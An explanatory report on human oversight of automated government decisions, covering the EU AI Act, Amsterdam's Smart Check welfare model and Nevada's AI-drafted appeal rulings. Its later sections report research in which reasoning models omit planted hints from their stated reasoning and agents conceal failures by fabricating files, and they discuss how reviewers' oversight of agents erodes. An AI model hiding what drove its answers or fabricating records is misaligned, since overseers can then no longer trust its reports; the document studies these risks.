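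The competence and training that the Act requires correspond roughly to what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access, and the authority it requires corresponds to causal power. Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 mentions a reviewer's incentives, which leaves a gap in the Act. A city could comply with the wording of both articles and still rank its caseworkers by the number of files they close, unless a regulator interprets "necessary support" broadly.

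The EDPS also says that human supervision does not by itself stop a decision from being automated. Where reviewers rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS wants the deployer to treat the system as if it were deciding alone and to organise oversight accordingly. This is a sensible default for an office that has not measured how its reviewers behave.

### Measures that could make oversight work

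The EDPS recommends that training like Daniel's cover how the system works and include examples of its failures. It cites research in which people who experienced failures during training showed less automation bias. The city could give Daniel twenty old files that the program got wrong and let him look for the errors. He would also need to know whether the city worries more about missed fraud or about wrongly frozen payments.

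The EDPS warns that the design of a screen, even its colours, can make people accept an output too hastily. The red bar above Marta's score is an example, and the vendor could remove it in an afternoon.

Airport security uses a more ambitious measure. Software called Threat Image Projection occasionally inserts a fictional weapon into the X-ray image of a bag, then immediately tells the screener whether they caught it. A benefits office could plant invented applications with wrong scores among the real ones. Daniel would have more reason to stay alert, and the office would learn how many of the planted errors he catches. If the program is wrong in 5% of cases, the office would have to fully investigate about 1,000 real files to get as many test cases as 50 planted errors provide. But the planted errors might be easier to spot than real ones, so the office would still need to investigate some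 real files.

The EDPS believes outside auditors should check the reviewers as well as the software. An audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. That figure alone does not show whether the officers deferred to the system or the system was usually right.

When there are too many decisions to review them all, the EDPS accepts sampling but wants larger samples where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low. It also wants people affected by a system to have simple ways to report errors, and reviewers to see those reports. Marta could then tell the city that the program misreads night work, and Daniel would see her report.

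The EDPS does not claim that any combination of these measures can make up for a system's defects. It argues that authorities should reject some uses, such as emotion recognition in recruitment, instead of assigning someone to supervise them.

### Who takes the blame

The researcher Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for what can happen to a person in Daniel's position. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure, which protects the technology's reputation.

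An accident in Tempe, Arizona, shows how easily people focus on the operator. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber car hit and killed a pedestrian while the safety driver, whose job was to watch the road, was watching a television show on her phone. Her distraction was serious, but the US National Transportation Safety Board also found that Uber's system did not do enough to ensure she was paying attention. Decades of research on vigilance had made such a lapse predictable.

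Critics fear that the AI Act will produce more people in this position. Suppose Marta is evicted because Daniel confirmed a wrong ranking. The city can show that he attended a course, that his screen warned him about automation bias and that he had a button to override the program. All of this is evidence that the city did its duty, but it also makes Daniel look more at fault. The records may not show that he had only six minutes per file.

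The Act, however, puts the legal duties on the vendor and the city, not on Daniel, and a regulator who finds the oversight inadequate would have to act against one of them. The danger comes mainly from employers, courts and newspapers looking for someone to blame after a mistake. A regulator could reduce that danger by asking what the city knew about the workload before asking why Daniel clicked. The EDPS similarly wants organisations to investigate the design of the oversight, the alerts and the procedures whenever something goes wrong, and not to use the reviewer as a scapegoat.

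Blame could also make reviewers less useful, because fear of it discourages them from overriding the system. A city that wants independent judgement therefore has to protect reviewers whose reasonable overrides turn out to be wrong. The Act does not expressly require this protection.

### The delay and the missing standards

The high-risk duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted that July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as benefit and credit scores, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules.

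Many existing systems will have longer to comply. If a bank already uses a credit score when the duties begin, the bank and its supplier need to comply only once the design changes significantly. The supplier can also keep selling the same unchanged version to other banks. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, so Marta's city could keep its present program until then. It is unclear whether retraining a model on new files each year would count as a significant design change. If it doesn't, some private systems could remain outside the rules for as long as they stay in use.

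The right to an explanation applies from a different date. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives 2 August 2026, because the postponement covers the chapter on high-risk systems and Article 86 is in another chapter. In practice, people may have to wait until December 2027, because the right depends on a system being classified as high-risk and the classification rules do not apply until then.

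The EU justified the delay partly by the late arrival of technical standards and of national authorities to enforce the rules. Articles 14 and 26 are short and general, and a standard is supposed to turn them into something an engineer can build and test. A company that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to meet the corresponding requirement. Without a standard, Marta's vendor has to decide for itself what it means for people to oversee a program "effectively", and each national regulator may judge its answer differently.

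The amended Act requires the Commission to write guidelines on Articles 14 and 26, paying particular attention to the needs of small companies and local public authorities. It sets a deadline of 1 August 2027 for separate guidelines on AI in regulated products. For the other guidelines, the preamble states only that support should be ready "in due time". The amendments also weakened a general duty to train staff. Organisations must now support their employees' understanding of AI but need not guarantee any particular level. Daniel's employer would still have to make sure he is competent, because he oversees a high-risk system.

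Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has already published a *Human oversight guideline* based on the June 2024 version of the Act. Cornelia Kutterer, a researcher at the Université Grenoble Alpes, suggests in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that organisations can also look to the GDPR for guidance. The Uber judgment would be a good place to start, since the Amsterdam court asked for evidence of what reviewers knew and did.

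The eventual standards could require very different kinds of proof. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* describes a range from simple checklists to expensive experiments that measure whether oversight works. A checklist would cover whether Daniel has taken a course and has an override button. An experiment would measure caseworkers' hits and false alarms on files with known errors. Small cities could hardly afford to run such experiments, but a vendor could run one for each product and give the results to every buyer. Each city would then have to check that its caseworkers have as much time and information as the people in the vendor's test.

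## Amsterdam's welfare fraud model: engineers, officials and welfare clients judge a system

Amsterdam spent about four years building and testing its own risk model, before any of the AI Act's duties applied. The model, called Smart Check (Slimme Check in Dutch), scored applications for welfare benefits. Its designers chose a type of model that people can read, left out nationality and gender, compared its mistakes across groups and asked welfare clients for advice. In November 2023 the city stopped the project because it could not rule out discrimination.

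MIT Technology Review, the newspaper Trouw and the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports examined the project together. Their fullest account is *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an MIT Technology Review article republished by the Pulitzer Center. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the technical analysis. The city gave the journalists several versions of the model, but privacy law kept it from sharing applicants' records. Lighthouse therefore wrote tests for city staff to run on the real data, and received only the totals. It had to trust those totals, and the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results.

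### Choosing whom to investigate

In Amsterdam, a caseworker checks each welfare application for irregularities and can pass it to an investigator. The investigator may request bank records, summon the applicant or visit their home unannounced, and the investigation can delay payment. Harry Bodaar, a former fraud investigator who advises the city on welfare policy, told the journalists that more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, and that in those cases the city may have "wrongly harassed people".

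The city wanted Smart Check eventually to replace caseworkers in selecting cases to investigate. It hoped to investigate fewer people and find mistakes in a larger share of cases. According to an internal projection, the model would keep up to 125 residents out of debt collection and save €2.4 million a year. People who receive too much welfare have to pay it back, which can put them in debt. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the main aim was to protect vulnerable people from such debt, not to catch as many fraudsters as possible.

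Toeslagen had given much the same reason for its childcare benefit model, so Amsterdam's officials knew how badly such a project could turn out. The city had also used a cruder tool, the Fraud Scorecard, which counted education, neighbourhood, parenthood and gender as risk factors.

### A score made of separate parts

Smart Check scored each application using 15 facts about the applicant, such as their total assets, the number of addresses on file and whether they had received benefits before. If the score was above 0.56, Smart Check marked the application for investigation.

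The model was an explainable boosting machine, which in its simplest form has a separate table for each fact about an applicant. The table for addresses, for example, contains one number for people with one address, another for people with two, and so on. During training, the software cycles through the facts many times, slightly adjusting one table at each step to reduce the remaining errors. The finished model scores an applicant by looking up one number in each table and adding the numbers together. Engineers can also include tables for pairs of facts, though this makes the model harder to read.

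Suppose Marta's city used a model like this with only four facts. All the numbers are invented.

| Part of the score | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Starting value, the same for everyone | −0.40 |
| Three addresses on file | +0.50 |
| Received benefits before | +0.30 |
| Income changes from month to month | +0.25 |
| Assets of €800 | −0.20 |
| Total | 0.45 |

The formula 1/(1 + e^−total) converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. Marta's score is 0.61, so an investigator gets her file. If her addresses had contributed nothing, the total would have been −0.05 and the score 0.49.

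Daniel could check this list by hand, as he could the points card, because the list is the model's actual computation. Three addresses add 0.50 for every applicant who has them. But he can't learn from the list why people who move frequently make more mistakes, or whether it is fair to hold this against Marta.

It also does not show how the model treats whole groups. The City of Amsterdam's *The Fairness Handbook* (2022) illustrates the problem with the example of a fictional British school that stops using nationality to select applicants but still admits hardly any foreigners, because postcode is closely related to nationality. Smart Check's designers left out postcodes as well as gender, nationality and age, but they still had to test whether any of the 15 remaining facts stood in for one of these.

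### Deciding what counts as fair

The designers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations of welfare recipients. Sennay Ghebreab of the University of Amsterdam, whose laboratory the city consulted, warned that old cases contain biases, as Toeslagen's training files probably did. The city acknowledged that deciding whether a past case had been "investigation-worthy" was partly subjective.

The city tested the first version on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators then examined the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse's figures show how much the judgment of this version's fairness depends on the measure used.

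| Original model | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, per 1,000 applicants | 346 | 530 |
| Wrongly flagged, per 1,000 applicants | 137 | 177 |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Chance of a flag for someone with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse by most of these measures, but flags on Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrong.

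The city wanted every group to bear the same burden of needless investigations, so it decided to equalise the number of people wrongly flagged per 1,000 applicants. That aim is sensible, but it can leave honest people in one group more likely to be flagged than honest people in another. The figures imply that about 530 in every 1,000 Dutch applicants gave no cause for investigation, compared with about 403 in every 1,000 non-Dutch applicants. If the model had wrongly flagged 137 per 1,000 in both groups, it would have met the city's standard, but an honest Dutch applicant would have had a 26% chance of being flagged and an honest non-Dutch applicant a 34% chance.

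By the city's measure, the first version was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch nationality, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men.

The city also measured its caseworkers' mistakes, which agencies rarely do before introducing a model. The caseworkers had the opposite biases, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often. Without this comparison, people could easily have assumed the old method was neutral.

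### Changing the weight of old cases

The team knew the city would cancel the project unless they corrected the bias, so they used reweighting, which makes some training cases count for more than others. Among past cases judged worth investigating, they gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one. Among the other cases, they did the reverse.

Suppose the training files cover 600 Western applicants, 240 of them (40%) with a serious mistake, and 400 non-Western applicants, also 240 of them (60%) with a serious mistake. The overall rate is 48%. Counting each faulty Western file as 1.2 files and each faultless one as about 0.87 raises the Western rate to 48%. Counting each faulty non-Western file as 0.8 files and each faultless one as 1.3 lowers the non-Western rate to 48%. The model is then less likely to treat facts that are common among non-Western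 applicants as signs of a mistake.

The reweighting largely worked. In the city's tests, the reweighted model wrongly flagged nearly equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants, and the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants closed as well. Internal tests suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than the caseworkers.

But the team had not tried to correct other biases, and the bias against men remained. Lighthouse found that full-time parents, whom the model already wrongly flagged more often than other people, fared even worse after the reweighting. The gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the share of flags that were wrong also grew. When one group makes more mistakes than another, an imperfect model generally cannot equalise all these measures at once, so someone has to decide which inequality to accept.

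Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, also warned that the model might treat migrants fairly as a whole but still discriminate against migrant women, or migrant women in certain neighbourhoods. A city can test for such combinations, but the groups soon become too small for a reliable comparison.

### The live pilot

In 2023 the city tried the model on nearly 1,600 real applications over a few months. According to the journalists, Smart Check flagged more people than caseworkers had, although the city had designed it to flag fewer, and it was no better at finding applications that deserved an investigation.

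The bias had also changed direction. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than others, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. Lighthouse found that it also wrongly flagged people with children more often, a disparity the city said it had not examined.

Lighthouse convincingly attributes the extra flags to the training data. More than half of the training cases were labelled as worth investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. A model trained on so many suspicious cases is likely to flag too many ordinary applications. The city could have corrected this by raising the 0.56 threshold.

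The change in bias is harder to explain, and some of it may have been chance. Suppose equal numbers of men and women had applied, and the model wrongly flagged 100 people, 55 of them women. It would have wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, but even an unbiased model would produce a gap at least that large more than a third of the time. A pilot of this size may therefore be too small to show whether a model discriminates. The City of Amsterdam calls the bias analysis inconclusive in its project overview.

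The same overview reports that Smart Check seemed to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, which contradicts the journalists' conclusion. The overview gives no figures, whereas Lighthouse based its conclusion on totals that the city itself calculated.

The accounts also disagree about how caseworkers took part. According to MIT Technology Review, a person reviewed the same applications alongside the model. Lighthouse reports that the model fully replaced the old selection process, so the city could no longer compare the two. According to the city's entry in the national Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, one employee decided whether an application the model had flagged needed investigating, a second investigated it and a third made the final decision.

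Only caseworkers who had not seen the label could have given the city an independent comparison. The city planned training and written instructions against automation bias, but the published results don't show how often employees rejected a flag.

### Who could change or stop the project

| Who | What they did | What they could decide |
|---|---|---|
| Data scientists and fraud investigators | Built and tested the model | Technical design |
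| The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte | Reviewed the project and approved it | Whether to give their approval |
| Hans de Zwart | Recommended in November 2023 that the city stop | Nothing, he only advised |
| Participation Council of welfare clients and advocates | Advised the city to stop in March 2022 | Nothing, it only advised |
| Alderman Rutger Groot Wassink, the politician responsible for social affairs | Stopped the pilot in November 2023 | Whether the project continued |
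| Elected city council | Learned of the pilot in March 2023 and backed the alderman's decision in April 2024 | Whether to support the alderman |

The Participation Council had 15 members, including people who received benefits. City employees presented Smart Check to the council in autumn 2021, and two more meetings followed. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, said members wanted to know whether the system would be to their advantage or disadvantage.

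The council concluded that the city should abandon the model. In its formal advice, it objected that the model was discriminatory because it counted age as a risk factor, and that the city was using algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control. It also argued that scoring every applicant was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

The city removed age and some other facts from the model but continued with the project. The council's main concern was whether the city should build the model at all, but it had influenced only how the model worked.

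The objection about proportion is disputable. A caseworker already read every application, and the city already held the data that Smart Check used, so the model would not have checked anyone who wasn't already being checked. But it would have used those data to calculate how suspicious each person was. Henk Kroon, who helps welfare clients in disputes, feared that officials could "hide themselves behind digital walls", which would make mistakes harder to correct.

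Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the Participation Council would never have approved Smart Check because "there was too much emotion" in the group. The members did fear another scandal, but they also gave reasons for their opposition, and the alderman later stopped the project for one of those reasons. A better appeal procedure might not have persuaded them. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes a survey of benefit recipients in which a hypothetical right of appeal increased trust in AI for welfare decisions only slightly and did not change respondents' basic opposition to it.

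The elected council had even less influence before the pilot, because it heard about the project only in the month the city planned to launch it. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member, felt the city was informing the councillors instead of asking them. She thought politicians should first have settled whether profiling was justified at all and what counted as bias, questions the engineers had already had to answer in their work.

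### The decision to stop

After the pilot, members of the team wanted perhaps another twelve months to improve the model. De Zwart advised against this because the city had not shown that Smart Check was useful enough to justify the risk of automating unequal treatment. Groot Wassink ended the project and later told the council that he would have found it hard to defend a pilot whose algorithm contained "enormous bias". The city put the cost at roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

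The city had reasonable grounds for trying Smart Check. Needless investigations were already harming people, the caseworkers' selection was also biased, and engineers can measure and adjust a model more easily than the habits of dozens of employees. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out that stopping Smart Check meant returning to a process the city knew was biased. The city promised a report on its caseworkers' biases but has postponed it several times.

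Van der Vliet said that welfare clients had always considered the existing system discriminatory. She and other advocates wanted the city to address the rising cost of living, the constant demands for paperwork and officials' distrust of clients. De Zwart suggested that the city could instead build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but do not apply.

The city abolished the Participation Council in 2024. A later advisory council for welfare has up to twelve seats, at least six of them for clients or representatives of their organisations (City of Amsterdam, *Wijzigingsbesluit verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet*, 2025). Smart Check's register entry, last changed in September 2025, lists the model as "out of use". The entry still includes fairer treatment and better selection than by staff among the model's advantages, and does not mention that the pilot cast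 doubt on both.

### Is it enough for a model to be reliable?

Amsterdam chose a readable model, but experts disagree about whether high-stakes decisions require one. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that they do in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). She objects to explaining an opaque model after the fact because the explanation cannot match the model completely. If it did, it could replace the model. She also denies that interpretability usually requires giving up accuracy. When the data consist of meaningful facts, such as income or criminal record, engineers can often build an interpretable model that performs about as well as an opaque one.

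The philosopher Alex John London takes the opposite view in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they were right to because it was effective. Other treatments had plausible explanations but turned out to be useless or harmful. London therefore thinks that carefully testing a system's accuracy matters more than explaining its reasoning.

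In *Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?* (2021), Durán and Jongsma similarly argue that a doctor can be justified in believing an opaque system's result if there is good evidence that the system is reliable, such as validation tests, a record of successful use and expert knowledge. But they add that a trustworthy result is not enough by itself to determine what the doctor should do. For instance, a program may correctly predict that a treatment would prolong a patient's life, but the patient may not want it.

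Smart Check partly supports Rudin's argument for interpretable models. The journalists could construct a hypothetical applicant and see how the model would score them, and an applicant could have disputed how a particular factor contributed to their score. But the city found the main biases by counting wrong flags in each group rather than by reading the model, a method that would also have worked on a model made of 500 decision trees. Rudin does not claim that interpretable models are automatically fair, and a city that chooses one still has to test it for bias.

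London, Durán and Jongsma would presumably also have advised the city to stop, because the pilot failed to show that the model was reliable. But the reweighted model had passed its earlier tests, so a city that trusted those results could have adopted it permanently. Evidence of reliability needs to come from the conditions in which people will use the system, and someone has to keep collecting it as those conditions change.

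Welfare also differs from medicine in how people check whether a system was right. If a program detects a tumour, a biopsy can usually confirm it. Whether an application was "investigation-worthy" depended on the opinion of Amsterdam's investigators, so a model could score well on accuracy by reproducing their prejudices. The argument from reliability is strongest where doctors or officials can check the outcome independently, which is often difficult in decisions about fraud.

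Even a reliable system leaves an individual with little to contest. If a city could prove that 90% of its flags were correct, that proof would not help an applicant who was wrongly flagged. She might be able to clear up the matter if the city told her that her three addresses had raised her score.

### What two citizens' juries preferred

The public may not want the same balance between accuracy and explanation in every field. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) describes two citizens' juries held in Manchester and Coventry in February 2019. In a citizens' jury, ordinary people hear from experts and discuss a policy question before they vote. Each jury had 18 members, selected to roughly match England's population, who met for five days and received £500.

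The jurors voted on which of three imaginary AI systems to use for diagnosing strokes, matching donated kidneys with patients, selecting job applicants and making decisions in criminal justice. System A explained its decisions fully but was less accurate than a human expert. System B was as accurate as an expert and gave a partial explanation. System C was more accurate than an expert and explained nothing.

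| Votes out of 36 | A: full explanation | B: partial explanation | C: most accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke diagnosis | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Kidney transplants | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Recruitment | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

In health care, jurors gave the most weight to the lives a more accurate system could save. In the kidney case, they compared a patient to a lottery winner, who needs to know that they won but not "which order the balls come up". In the other two fields, they gave more weight to whether people could learn from a decision and improve their prospects, and whether others could find and correct biases. An explanation can help a rejected job applicant write a better application, but a stroke patient can do little with an explanation of how a program read a scan.

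The votes show what these jurors valued under the conditions they were given, not how the public would vote on a particular product. The two juries also differed on recruitment, where Coventry gave 14 of its 18 votes to system B and Manchester split its votes evenly between the three systems. Rudin would object to the choice jurors were given, because the organisers set the accuracy levels so that a better explanation always meant more mistakes. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* told participants in its survey experiments that such a trade-off is common in practice, so the same objection applies.

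The juries did not consider welfare. Checking people for fraud is more like criminal justice than stroke diagnosis, because officials act on a suspicion that the person may want to dispute. The jurors might therefore have favoured a readable model like Smart Check. But they could choose only between three AI systems, whereas Amsterdam's Participation Council advised the city to use none.

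## Language models and AI agents: approving work nobody can follow in full

Amsterdam's Smart Check produced one number from 15 facts about an applicant. A language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, can write the whole decision, including findings of fact, legal citations and a conclusion. An AI agent uses such a model to take a series of actions, such as looking up tax records, emailing an employer and changing a payment. Either way, the reviewer has much more to check than a score, and mistakes can be as well written as the text around them.

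### Nevada's drafted rulings

People who are refused unemployment benefits in Nevada can appeal. A referee, a state employee who acts much like a judge, holds a hearing and writes a decision. In 2024 the state's employment department hired Google to build a tool that reads the hearing transcript and documents, looks up Nevada law and earlier appeals in a database, and drafts the ruling. That September, Gizmodo's *Google's AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits* described how referees would review the drafts. They would sign a draft if they agreed with it, and otherwise revise it, in which case the department would investigate the discrepancy.

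Suppose Marta appeals against the freeze on her housing benefit, and the officer who hears her case gets a draft like this. The officer has to check that each finding matches what people said at the hearing, that the cited law exists and applies, and that the conclusion follows. She also has to notice what is missing. If the tool never opened the payslips from Marta's second employer, the draft may still read smoothly, and nothing in it would show that they were left out.

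If each draft contains 40 statements, each with a 99% chance of being right, and the mistakes are independent, about a third of drafts will contain at least one mistake. Many of the mistakes will be harmless, but the officer can't tell whether a mistake is harmless until she has found it.

The department's estimates of how long this takes have changed. The 2024 figures come from The Nevada Independent's *Nevada agencies eye artificial intelligence to speed jobless claims, DMV queries*, the 2025 figures from Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025), and the 2026 figures from The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*.

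| | Writing a decision without AI | AI draft | Referee's check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 3 hours on average | Up to 5 minutes | No estimate |
| May 2025 | 15 minutes to a day | 2 minutes | 3 to 5 minutes |
| March 2026 | 10 minutes to several hours | 5 minutes | 10 to 30 minutes |

Morgan Shah of Nevada Legal Services, which represents claimants, told Gizmodo that the state will save time only if the review is "very cursory". That claim is probably too strong for an average case, because half an hour of checking would still save more than two hours. But hearings can last up to five hours. At a speaking rate of 150 words a minute, a five-hour hearing produces a 45,000-word transcript, which takes about three hours to read. A referee with 30 minutes therefore has to rely on memory for most of the hearing.

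Carl Stanfield, the department's information chief, sees that memory as the safeguard. Referees "participated in that hearing, so they know what they're looking for", he told Route Fifty. This is a good argument, since Allegheny's call workers also corrected wrong scores using information the model lacked. But referees used to decide what the evidence showed while writing the ruling, and now they read a drafted account of it first. The state could reduce anchoring by having referees record the outcome and their main findings before they open the draft.

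Nevada DETR's *Transforming Public Service* (2025), the department's entry for a technology award, emphasises that referees keep full authority over every decision. The department also says that faster rulings get money to eligible people sooner and that the tool makes decisions more consistent. The department claims that the tool cut decision time by up to 75%, but the entry does not report how often referees changed a draft.

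That entry and Route Fifty both describe the tool as already in use in 2025. But in March 2026, The Nevada Independent reported that the department was still testing it on old appeals and planned to start using it "in the coming weeks". Disappointing accuracy had delayed the launch. Stanfield had told Route Fifty that the backlog was nearly gone, but the tool can hardly be the main reason, since according to Gizmodo the number of waiting appeals had already fallen from more than 40,000 to under 5,000 by September 2024.

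During testing, the tool sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law and did not gather information from all the documents. The department's director, Christopher Sewell, says both problems have been fixed. The contract requires the tool to reach a decision that state workers judge correct in nine cases out of ten, and the state wants a somewhat higher rate. If exactly 90% of drafts are correct, a referee removes more errors than she adds only if she is more than nine times as likely to reverse a wrong draft as a correct one. A referee who attended the hearing may well manage this, but the state would have to measure it to find out.

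A missed factual error may be hard to correct later. Elizabeth Carmona, a senior attorney at Nevada Legal Services, told Gizmodo that a district court can't substitute its own judgement for the referee's on questions of fact. If a referee signs a ruling based on an invented fact, the court may have to let the ruling stand.

The human resources consultant Bryan Driscoll writes in *Wrong answers, faster*, a 2026 opinion piece in The Nevada Independent, that the state has now introduced the tool. He argues that people will come to see a referee who keeps rejecting drafts as the bottleneck. The rule that the department investigates every disagreement could add to this pressure, as the monthly discussions of overrides did in Allegheny County. But the investigations could also show Google and the department where the tool goes wrong, and much depends on whether the department investigates the draft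 or the referee.

Two American federal courts have issued orders with errors that came from AI drafting. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges' Responses Owning Up to AI Use* reports that court staff used AI to draft orders that misquoted state law, named people who were not in the case and attributed invented quotations to defendants. According to Reuters' *Two federal judges say use of AI led to errors* (2025), both judges said the orders had not gone through their offices' usual review. The cases therefore show that a finished-looking draft can go out before anyone has reviewed it, not that careful reviewers miss such errors. One judge now requires a second independent review and a printed copy of every cited case, and the other has banned his clerks and interns from drafting with AI.

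### Written reasons and the computation behind them

When a language model drafts a ruling, the reasons it gives may not mention whatever determined the result. The model produces the reasons in the same way as the result, one small piece of text at a time. For each piece, it runs all the text so far through billions of learned weights to find a likely continuation. The reasons can therefore make the ruling seem more transparent than a score of 0.81 even when they leave out what decided it.

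Newer "reasoning models" write out a long chain of thought before they answer. This text affects the answer, because the model calculates each word partly from the earlier ones. But the model does not write out the calculation behind each word.

Researchers test whether a model's stated reasoning is complete by planting a hint in a multiple-choice question, such as a statement that a professor favours answer C. If the model then switches to C, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether its reasoning mentions the professor. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in such tests by Chen and colleagues in 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Older kinds of model did worse. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet's highest acknowledgement rate for any hint was only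 about 7%.

Young repeated the test with 12 models that anyone can download, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The models acknowledged the hints in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases. Training methods and model family predicted the rate better than size did, so an agency can't assume that a larger model's explanations are more complete.

Where the acknowledgement appears also matters to a reviewer. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) checked 10,506 wrong answers that matched the hint, searching the thinking text and the final answer separately for words related to the hint.

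| | Final answer mentions the hint | Final answer omits it |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking text mentions the hint | 32.4% | 55.4% |
| Thinking text omits it | 0.5% | 11.8% |

The final answer did not mention the hint in about 67% of cases, but the hint was missing from both the answer and the thinking text in only about 12%. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale had the highest rate of acknowledgement in Young's first paper, but in the second paper it mentioned the hint only in its thinking text in 92.5% of cases. A model can therefore score well on a test of its reasoning while people who read only its answers learn almost nothing about what influenced those answers.

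These percentages are approximate. Young searched for keywords such as "source" and "pattern", which can appear for other reasons, and a model may mention a professor without acknowledging his influence on its answer. Some models might also have chosen the same wrong answer without a hint. Young notes that the classification method alone can change measured rates by up to 30 percentage points. Still, the gap between the thinking text and the final answer is large and almost always in the same direction.

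In an appeal, the original refusal could act as a hint. Suppose the tool reads that the city suspected Marta of fraud, then drafts a ruling against her that gives her irregular payslips as the reason and never mentions the suspicion. The officer could agree with every sentence and not notice that the suspicion had determined the outcome. To test for this, the city could remove the original decision from a few hundred old files, run the tool again and see how many outcomes change.

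A ruling can be right even if the reasons given for it are incomplete. Human judges may also reach a conclusion first and find the arguments afterwards, and other people then assess those arguments against the evidence and the law. A reviewer can likewise identify a wrongly cited law without knowing what led the model to cite it. An influence left out of the reasons does the most harm in close cases, where a skilled writer could justify either result and a reviewer would find nothing in the reasons to object to.

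### From one draft to sixty actions

A reviewer overseeing an AI agent has to oversee its process as well as its result. Suppose Marta's city uses an agent for the early stages of an investigation. The agent takes 60 actions on her file and stops 12 times to ask Daniel for permission.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer" because this kind of work wears down the abilities it requires. Their position paper draws on other people's research, and some parts of the argument are better supported than others.

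They begin with the roles an agent's user has to combine. The user wants to get a task done but must also authorise actions, check their accuracy and foresee harm. This describes a programmer with a coding agent well, and several of the studies they cite are about programmers. Daniel isn't using the agent for himself, so a benefits office could more easily separate the roles by giving approvals to someone who doesn't have to close the file. But if Daniel has a quota, he has much the same conflict as the programmer.

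Second, an agent produces reasoning, plans, searches and messages faster than a person can read them. If each of the 60 actions on Marta's file leaves 200 words of records, Daniel has 12,000 words to read, which would take about 48 minutes, and he has six minutes per file. He could read only the final letter, but then he might miss that the agent had looked up the tax record of another woman with the same name. Mitchell and colleagues also cite research in which agents concealed failures, for instance by fabricating files, so a summary written by the agent cannot replace the records.

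Repeated requests for permission can lead to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. With 12 requests per file and 80 files a day, Daniel would have to answer 960 requests, one every 30 seconds for eight hours. He would be very unlikely to consider each one. But direct evidence about agents is still limited and includes many self-reports of boredom from programmers. A high approval rate would not prove that people had stopped paying attention, since most of the requests may deserve approval.

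Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often use people's approval to train and evaluate their systems. If tired reviewers approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim, training will favour such output, which is harder to examine critically. They present this as a risk and do not claim to have measured it.

Such a loop could form in Nevada. The department's award entry describes a "virtuous cycle" in which referees' decisions and feedback improve the tool. That would work if referees examine the drafts closely. But if they sign most drafts after a quick look, their approvals would reinforce the tool's mistakes. The department could prevent this by updating the tool only with cases that a second referee has decided independently.

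### Do people lose the skill?

Bainbridge's argument that supervisors lose skills they no longer practise is central to Mitchell and colleagues' case. The best-known recent evidence comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025), which studied four Polish centres that introduced AI to help doctors spot adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. The centres still performed some examinations without AI, so the researchers could compare doctors' unaided performance in the three months before and the three months after AI was introduced.

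Doctors working without AI found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before AI was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards. The difference of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) is unlikely to be due to chance alone. The result is more worrying because all 19 doctors were experienced.

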